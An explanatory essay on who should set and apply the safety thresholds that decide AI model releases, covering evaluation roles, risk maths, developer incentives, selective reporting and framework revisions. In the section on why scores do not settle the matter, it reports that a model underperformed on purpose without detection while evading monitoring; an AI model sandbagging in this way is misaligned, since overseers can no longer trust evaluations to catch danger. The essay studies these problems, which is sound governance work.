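# Who should set the pass/fail thresholds for AI model releases?

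## What is decided when an AI model is cleared for release, and who decides it?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for a short list of severe harms, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems escaping human control. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At most AI companies, the people who choose the tests, run them and decide whether the results are good enough all answer to the company that will earn money from the model.

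Clearing a model for release involves five roles: choosing the measure, running it, setting the threshold, judging whether the model has met it, and deciding on release. An invented model, Larch, illustrates these roles. Its developer has finished training it and plans to launch in six weeks. Staff worry that Larch could help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the safety team chooses a proxy measure, a set of 200 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Engineers run the measure by asking Larch the questions and marking its answers. Larch gets 71% right.

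Whether 71% is alarming depends on the threshold, the result at which a model passes or fails, or at which it needs stronger protection. The developer's managers had set theirs at 75%. A review group now judges whether Larch has reached it. Larch's score is below the threshold, but one reviewer points out that the engineers allowed only one attempt at each question, and a patient user would try several times. The group has to decide how much that matters. The chief executive then decides whether to launch Larch, when, and to which customers, considering revenue and rival products as well as the test.

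Only someone who can stop the launch is a gatekeeper. The engineers who mark Larch's answers are testers, and the review group is an adviser if the chief executive can overrule it. An outside university laboratory that runs the 200 questions and gets an alarming result can delay or stop the launch only if the developer or the law gives it that power.

Launch is also the last of several such decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. A model can do damage before any customer sees it if someone steals it or if it takes harmful actions on the company's systems.

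### What the thresholds measure

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what users can make it do despite its safeguards. OpenAI's biology evaluations, for instance, cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that a developer or regulator might apply.

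A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than that counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties to test it, secure it and report serious incidents. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model has passed the threshold, even before training ends. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods keep reducing the amount needed to train a capable model. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

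A capability threshold describes something a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

A risk threshold specifies a likelihood and a size of harm. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, operators must cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

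Risk thresholds come closest to what the public cares about, but they are the hardest to apply. Aviation regulators have long records of component failures, whereas AI developers have few incidents to count, a product with countless uses, and adversaries who adapt. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first setting an acceptable level of risk, then modeling how capabilities lead to harm, and using that model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

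To use invented figures for Larch, suppose that ten people a year attempt a biological attack and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about one in 1,000. If society will accept two in 1,000, the capability threshold is the point at which a model's help would double an attacker's chance of success. With forty attackers a year, the risk would exceed the limit even without Larch's help. Developers' capability thresholds rarely include such estimates. Koessler and colleagues surveyed the early policies in 2024 and found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was.

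### Two judgements in sequence

Most developers of the largest models have published a safety framework, a policy that lists their thresholds and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, describes a common "if-then" structure with two thresholds. The first is a capability threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must apply safeguards, which are measures to limit the harm the model can do. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The second threshold is the most risk that can acceptably remain, given how well the safeguards work.

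Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same order. Staff assess the "inherent" risk of the model without protections, apply mitigations, assess the "residual" risk, and then decide whether to accept it. A model that reaches no capability threshold skips the later steps because Google already deems its risk acceptable. If staff wrongly conclude that a model reaches no threshold, nobody decides whether its residual risk is acceptable.

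OpenAI went through both steps in the late summer of 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Under its written threshold, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Staff worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so they built a fresh version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. They also had experts set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

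The second judgement rested on different evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI backed up those refusals with automated filters and monitoring, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model on September 3. In the announcement, OpenAI did not estimate the remaining risk or give a figure for the most risk it would accept.

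Other companies word the second judgement similarly. Google looks for an "acceptable level" of residual risk, and Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also considers benefits, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for periodic reports explaining whether they justify its models' risks.

Any such judgement needs a baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum describes two. A developer can measure its model's risk against a fixed point, such as the world in 2023, or measure only the risk the model adds to what is already on the market. The fixed baseline is consistent but penalises a careful company whose rivals release models with weaker protections. The marginal baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five developers in turn release models that each raise the yearly chance of an attack by 10%, each developer can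 fairly call its own contribution small, but the chance rises by about 60% overall.

### Why a score does not settle the matter

Larch's 71% came from one attempt per question. Suppose the engineers let it search the scientific literature and check its own work, and the score rises to 79%. Both scores are accurate, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This effort to draw out a model's abilities is called elicitation. A developer that does too little of it may release a dangerous model, an error known as a false pass. The opposite error, a false block, holds back a safe model.

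OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since outsiders may later find better techniques. Google likewise warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than the company put into testing for them.

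A low evaluation score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. These conditions were staged, and OpenAI found Astra more respectful of safety restrictions overall than its predecessor.

No test directly measures a written criterion such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance". OpenAI therefore uses "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance which suggest that a model may have reached the written capability. Its reviewers then apply "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Google uses "alert thresholds" as an early warning. If a model reaches one and staff conclude that it is still far from the dangerous capability and that its risks remain acceptable, their response may include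 updating the alert threshold. That may be right, for example when a test turns out to be too easy, but it means the same company interprets the alert and changes the threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic goes further and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the model is safe, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. A purely numerical rule would leave less room for interpreting test results, but someone would still have to choose the test. Astra's perfect score shows how quickly a test can stop distinguishing between strong models.

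### Who fills the roles by default

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and the practice spread after sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the risks they would not tolerate.

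Legislators have since built on it with two provisions that still leave developers to set the thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

OpenAI and Anthropic have set out in some detail who does what.

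| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Company teams, using threat models that the internal Safety Advisory Group approves | Company specialists |
| Running it | Company teams, plus outside testers if OpenAI sees a need and finds it feasible | Company specialists, plus outside parties "as appropriate" |
| Setting the threshold | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves |
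| Judging whether the model has met it | The advisory group, whose recommendations go to leadership | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, from a draft by company specialists |
| Deciding on release | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI's advisory group only advises. The company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. OpenAI's board is an internal gatekeeper that can reverse a release decision. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must both approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous. Anthropic also plans to have outside reviewers publish comments on its risk reports, and requires such a review in some cases. These reviewers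 cannot stop a launch, though their comments can embarrass the company.

These arrangements are not settled. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic has already recast its thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't. Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

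Few people in the field defend this division of labour as ideal, and even some developers do not. Proposals differ on which part to change. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the threshold by defining how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether the threshold has been met by determining whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

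It makes a practical difference which of the five roles are taken away from the developer. If outsiders ran Larch's test and the developer kept the other roles, the 79% score might be disclosed, but the managers could still move the threshold to 80%. If a regulator fixed the threshold at 75% and the developer kept the testing, the engineers could stop at one attempt per question and report 71%. If outsiders both ran the test and set the threshold, the chief executive could still launch the model unless somebody else had the power to block it.

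## Why might a developer set the wrong threshold for its own model?

A developer can run its tests honestly and still set the wrong threshold. No test separates safe models from dangerous ones perfectly, so any threshold will pass some dangerous models and block some safe ones. A stricter threshold passes fewer dangerous models but blocks more safe ones.

Doctors face the same trade-off. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of breast cancer screening. If radiologists order further checks whenever a scan suggests at least a 5% chance of cancer, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a threshold of 2%, they might catch 95 and alarm 50. The scans and the radiologists are equally good in both cases, so choosing between the thresholds means deciding how many false alarms an extra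 detected cancer is worth.

A developer loses revenue when a safe model is blocked, but most of the harm from releasing an unsafe one falls on strangers. In medical screening, by contrast, patients bear the harm from both kinds of error.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose every new model gets a danger score. Safe models score 0 on average and dangerous models score 2. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. One model in ten is dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing a dangerous one brings a loss L, and blocking a model brings neither.

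A gatekeeper should block a model when the expected loss from releasing it exceeds the expected benefit. Before the test, safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. The score then shifts those odds. With these two curves, a dangerous model is e^(2x − 2) times as likely as a safe one to get a score of x. The gatekeeper should therefore block the model if

e^(2x − 2) × L > 9 × B

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the rule:

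block if x > 1 + ½ ln(9B/L)

A score of 1 is equally likely to come from a safe model or an unsafe one. The rest of the formula raises the cut-off when safe models are common or valuable, and lowers it when the possible harm is large. Swets and colleagues give the general version of the formula, which engineers derived in 1954 to detect signals in noise.

If the loss is fifty times the benefit (L = 50B), the cut-off is 0.14. At that cut-off, about 3% of dangerous models pass and 44% of safe ones fail. Blocking that many safe models gives up a lot of benefit, but the losses avoided outweigh it.

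Now suppose the developer receives the whole benefit and bears only a tenth of the loss. From its point of view L is 5B, and the same formula gives a cut-off of 1.29. With the same test, about 24% of dangerous models now pass, and only 10% of safe ones fail. Out of 1,000 models, the developer releases about 311 more safe ones, worth 311B, and about 21 more dangerous ones, which cause society losses of more than 1,000B. Its managers could publish this threshold, follow it exactly and believe they were being careful.

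The example depends on the developer receiving the whole benefit, which is rarely true. Customers also benefit from a product, and Koessler and colleagues point out that company revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. A developer that receives a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the loss would choose 0.14, because the two fractions cancel. The incentive argument therefore holds only if a developer's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit.

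A developer may tolerate too much risk if it would bear only part of the cost of an accident. This is probably the case for very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. The Dutch nuclear regulator, as Koessler and colleagues describe, requires an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. If the smaller accident would already bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to be stricter about the larger one. For smaller harms, lawsuits and lost customers may make a developer bear most of the cost, so this concern is much weaker.

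A developer could also set a lax threshold out of optimism. If its managers gave full weight to the harm but thought that only one model in a hundred was dangerous, they would choose a cut-off of 1.34, slightly laxer than the one chosen by the developer who ignores nine-tenths of the loss. They might be right about their models, so someone who sees only the threshold cannot tell whether it came from self-interest, optimism or good information.

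People who set thresholds seldom publish the odds they assume or their ratio of benefit to loss, though doing so would help. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision-makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their choices, or do not know that they have assumed one. The ratio is even harder to see in AI developers' capability thresholds because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, these thresholds stand in for risk without stating it.

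The share of dangerous models may itself depend on the threshold. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) makes this point about drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Looser standards of evidence encourage companies to run trials of less promising drugs, because those drugs then have a better chance of approval. If a lax threshold led AI developers to submit riskier models, so that one in five was dangerous, the right cut-off in the example would fall from 0.14 to −0.26. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models a regulator who considers applicants' reactions when choosing a threshold.

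None of this shows that any particular developer has acted on the incentive. Many staff at these companies care about harms that would never cost their employer money. Developers, including Anthropic, have revised their thresholds, but a revision can reflect new evidence, commercial pressure or both.

### Choosing which test counts

A developer with a sensible threshold can still get the wrong answer if it chooses which version of the test to rely on. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one version. If engineers run five independent versions and managers accept the most reassuring result, the model is stopped only if it fails all five. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the model passes 67% of the time. With ten versions, it would pass 89% of the time.

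Assuming the five results are independent overstates the chance of at least one pass, because a model that does badly on one version of a test will often do badly on the next. That chance would be about 49% if the results had a correlation of 0.5, and would stay at 20% if they always agreed.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these figures applies. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) studies a similar problem in public rankings of language models, where a developer can test many variants privately and submit the best. For one family of models, the correlation between variants' scores was 0.46 when the researchers resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. An auditor who sees only the submitted score doesn't know the correlation or the number of attempts. Meta, for example, tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model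 on one ranking platform before a release.

Picking the best of several results can improve a score even when the models are identical. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers entered identical copies of a model in a public ranking and raised its score by choosing whichever copy scored higher by chance. Entering different versions raised it further. Selection works equally well for lowering a score, which is what developers want on a test of dangerous abilities.

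Engineers can also run many versions of the same test cheaply by varying the wording of the questions, the randomness of the model's answers and the method for scoring them. Four wordings, three randomness settings and five scoring methods make sixty versions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that an extra run costs almost nothing, whereas the expense of recruiting people limits how many versions of a study a psychologist can try. The choice of version can decide the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examined how the software built around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

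Engineers who don't intend to deceive anyone may still look hard for faults in the version that gave an alarming result and accept the reassuring one without a second look.

A model can also pass because the developer's study was too small. If twenty novices with a model's help do no better at a laboratory task than twenty without it, the model may be harmless, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that researchers who test for dangerous assistance should worry more about missing a real effect than about raising a false alarm, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioural science. It recommends studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. To call a model safe, researchers would have to show that its effect lies within limits they had set beforehand, so a finding of "no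 significant difference" would not be enough.

Scientists in other fields try to limit such discretion through preregistration, in which they record the test, the analysis and the meaning of each possible result before collecting any data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit only to reports that say whether the developer had committed to that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Preregistered plans may contain dangerous information, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that government AI institutes store them securely and have independent reviewers check them before testing starts.

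If Larch's developer commits to one version of the test and a threshold of 75%, it cannot run five versions and keep the best, or raise the threshold to 80% after seeing a score of 79%. In the example above, this lowers a dangerous model's chance of passing from 67% back to 20%.

Committing to a threshold early doesn't help if the threshold is too lax. A developer that writes down 1.29 a year before the test still releases 24% of dangerous models. It can also commit to an easy test, or to one that does little to draw out the model's abilities. Koessler and colleagues point out that fixing a limit on risk in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but gives it a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate of the risk.

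Some changes to a testing plan are justified. OpenAI had good reason to build a new version of ExploitBench when it suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training. A ban on changing tests would have kept a faulty one in use, but if repairs are allowed, someone has to judge whether a proposed change really is a repair.

Evidence from other sciences on whether preregistration works is mixed. In parapsychology, where most scientists expect the hypotheses to be false, *Study preregistration* found that researchers reported support for 16% of hypotheses in preregistered studies and 46.6% in studies that weren't preregistered. *Preregistration in practice* found no such gap in psychology, contrary to its hypothesis, although the preregistered studies had larger samples. Both comparisons could mislead, since researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't.

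*The Uptake of Preregistration* examined 134 preregistered sports science articles that stated a hypothesis. The original registration contained no hypothesis for 80 of them and a different hypothesis for another 13. An AI developer's advance commitment would likewise mean little unless someone compared it with what the developer eventually did.

### Deciding for other people

A developer that avoided all these errors and set its threshold at exactly 0.14 would still have decided how much risk other people must bear. B and L are partly value judgements, because anyone who estimates them has to put a value on human lives, decide how much future generations count, and choose how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

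One argument for letting regulators set the thresholds is that they have better incentives than developers, because the harms fall largely on people outside the company. Another is that they have more legitimacy. Even a company that acted purely in the public interest would lack the authority to decide what level of danger strangers should accept, whereas the public can hold a regulator to account through the government.

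Koessler and colleagues draw on an older argument about offshore oil. Norwegian rules require oil platform operators to set their own limits for major accident risk, on the principle that whoever creates a hazard is responsible for controlling it. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) analyse this practice using expected utility theory, which ranks choices by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. They conclude that limits set by industry would not in general serve society, and that the authorities should set any such limits. However, after receiving reports in 2020 and 2021, the Norwegian regulator, Havtil, compared four options in *a practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, including improving the current system and extending the regulatory requirements.

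Authorities also disagree widely about the right limit. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Technical expertise alone evidently does not settle the limit, which strengthens the case for having a publicly accountable body set it. But the disagreement also shows that such a body has no reliable way to find the right number.

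AI developers could gain some legitimacy by asking the public or regulators what risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' policies, gave one developer 0% on this point because it found no sign that the developer had asked either.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of expert opinion. Researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds.

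| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

Participants in the survey disagreed most with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay within them (+1.44). They were more willing to let companies judge whether a model had reached a threshold (+0.79), although they preferred accredited third parties for that role (+1.28).

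The results support only half of the case for regulators, because experts rejected control by companies but did not want governments to decide alone either. A panel that includes everyone is easy to support, but deciding who prevails when its members disagree is harder. Only about a fifth of the participants worked in the private sector, and the survey assumed that thresholds were useful. It also measured opinions about who should decide, which are weak evidence of who would decide well.

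### How an outsider would err

An outside gatekeeper has incentives too. A regulator will face an inquiry if it approves a model that then helps someone kill thousands of people, but if it blocks a model that would have sped up medical research, the patients who would have benefited will never know. Similarly, Congress strengthened the FDA in 1938 after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, and again in 1962 after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad.

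Suppose an outsider gives full weight to the loss from a dangerous model but only a tenth of the proper weight to the benefit of a safe one. With L = 50B, the formula gives a cut-off of about −1.0, which stops almost all dangerous models but also fails 84% of safe ones. The last column of the table counts all benefits and losses to society.

| Who sets the threshold | Cut-off | False passes | False blocks | Net benefit per 1,000 models |
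|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs everything fully | 0.14 | 3% | 44% | 343B |
| Developer bearing a tenth of the loss | 1.29 | 24% | 10% | −388B |
| Outsider counting a tenth of the benefit | −1.01 | 0.1% | 84% | 134B |

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) finds both kinds of bias in a formal model of drug approval. An applicant pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, but ignores the applicant's profit. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, giving the applicant control leads to too many harmful approvals, while an evaluator that commits to a standard in advance makes no errors.

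The ranking often reverses when research is expensive or delay is harmful. The evaluator then imposes what Henry and Ottaviani call a "draconian standard", and too few products reach the market. Applicants also abandon research too early, because they pay for the studies and are unlikely to meet the standard. If research costs enough, society does better when the applicant has control.

That result gives AI developers less support than it seems to. In the model, an applicant with control decides when to stop its research and submit the product, but the evaluator can still reject it. An AI developer that sets its own threshold and approves its own release has no separate evaluator to reject it.

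Outsiders do not all lean towards caution either. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that outside testers who depend on AI companies for work may produce favourable results to keep their customers. Having someone other than the developer set the threshold therefore changes the bias but does not by itself remove it. To remove it, whoever sets the threshold would have to be accountable for the benefits they block as well as the harms they allow.

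Which bias does more damage depends on the size of the loss relative to the benefit. When the loss is fifty times the benefit, the developer's threshold is worse for society than blocking every model, while the cautious outsider's still yields a net benefit. If the loss is only five times the benefit and the two biases stay the same, the developer's threshold is better than the outsider's, with a net benefit of about 558B per 1,000 models compared with about 485B. The best threshold would yield 692B. The case for an outside gatekeeper is therefore strongest for the catastrophic harms that safety frameworks cover, and much weaker for ordinary ones.

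## How have developers set, applied and changed their own thresholds?

A developer that gains more from a release than it stands to lose has a reason to set a lax threshold. By late 2026, developers had published three years of policies, revisions and decisions that can help show whether they have done so. The companies wrote most of this record themselves, so it is most complete where they wanted to explain a decision.

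### Who inside the company can say no

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, can only make recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the resulting decisions. Under procedures OpenAI published in November 2026, a model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the advisory group also decides whether to publish a safety incident when staff disagree.

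Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives much of this work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision with the chief executive. Colleagues first look for weaknesses in the draft risk report, and both decision-makers see their criticism. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the papers after the decision. The officer also rules on what the policy means and receives staff reports of breaches.

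Anthropic has some checks on that concentration of duties. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and they can report it to someone other than the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. At least 200 employees see each risk report unredacted. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

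The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework left approval of response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Google has published less than the other two companies about how these bodies would settle a dispute with product managers.

These arrangements let testers reach senior people without going through a product team. At OpenAI and Anthropic, however, the last person they can appeal to is the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue. Testers can record an objection and force someone senior to answer it, but they cannot stop the launch.

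### How to tell a correction from a retreat

Developers have changed their thresholds often, and some changes were surely improvements. The Larch example shows how an outsider might judge a change. Larch scored 79% on 200 questions, or 158 right answers, against a threshold of 75%. Suppose the engineers then notice that 20 of the questions have answers in any undergraduate textbook, and that Larch got all 20 right. Dropping those questions is a fair correction, and Larch still fails with 138 right answers out of 180, or 77%. If the managers also raise the threshold to 80%, they need a reason other than the textbook questions.

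The most useful evidence about a changed threshold would be a verdict on the same model under both the old rule and the new one. If the verdicts match, the change did not affect the release. If the model passes only under the new rule, the case for releasing it depends entirely on the stated reasons for the change, and it matters whether the managers knew the result when they made it. A developer could also apply the old rule to earlier models. If it would have stopped several models now in wide use without apparent harm, it was probably too strict, although some harms are hard to see.

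A long run of changes can also be informative. If each correction were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, ten loosenings in a row would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. But a company that was very uncertain when it wrote its first rules may have made them all too cautious, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen them.

### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 was the set of protections it required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to protect the model's weights against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. An amended footnote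 extended this exception to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic argued in its changelog that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model. The argument has some merit, but a single thief who posts the weights online also gives large numbers of people an unguarded model. The argument therefore depends on how likely such a theft is, which Anthropic did not estimate.

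Anthropic did not change the capability threshold, but it narrowed what the threshold required. In the same month, it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove a retreat. That depends on whether Anthropic's security already met the old standard on May 13, which the changelog leaves out.

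When Anthropic made an earlier revision in October 2024, it admitted that it had fallen short of the first version in four ways, which it lists in its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it had replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests could not establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

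Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and then relaxed several of the rules involved. It moved full assessments from every three months to every six, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. It also turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards.

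The reasons are plausible. Anthropic found that teams on a three-month schedule spent time repeating tests that they could have spent improving them. Some changes also made the policy stricter. The same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and another revision in March 2025 added one for helping state weapons programmes. Still, Anthropic alone judged whether its own lapses mattered, and outsiders know about them because it chose to publish them.

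### Lowering the standard because of rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause leaves the capability threshold unchanged but loosens the later judgement about how much risk may remain.

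Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and a rival's unguarded model will help all of them. OpenAI's strict filters might turn away 95, who would then go to the rival, so relaxing the filters to turn away only 80 would do little extra harm. This is true only if the attackers know about the rival's model and find it just as useful. The rival might also later repair its safeguards or withdraw the model, so a fair use of the clause would include restoring the old standard if that happens.

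The clause has some merit because OpenAI wrote it before it had a particular launch to justify, and because OpenAI must announce any change, which outsiders can then contest. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and the clause makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Version 3 dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

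When it announced the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described what had gone wrong with the old one. Thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. The strictest protections looked unachievable for a single company, since a RAND report on securing model weights described its top security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have betrayed the policy's intent.

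Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, which depend on its competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that reach its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all rivals at that level have good safety measures, it will delay until it at least matches them. Neither promise covers a close rival with poor safeguards, which is the situation where a race would be most dangerous and where Anthropic believes pausing alone would achieve least. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where no promise applies.

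This was a weaker commitment, and Anthropic did not present it as a technical correction. It said it was making the change before its models reached the higher levels. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on that assessment alone, it had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised. Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy when it was close to a threshold, though not after a failed test.

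Outside opinion was mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

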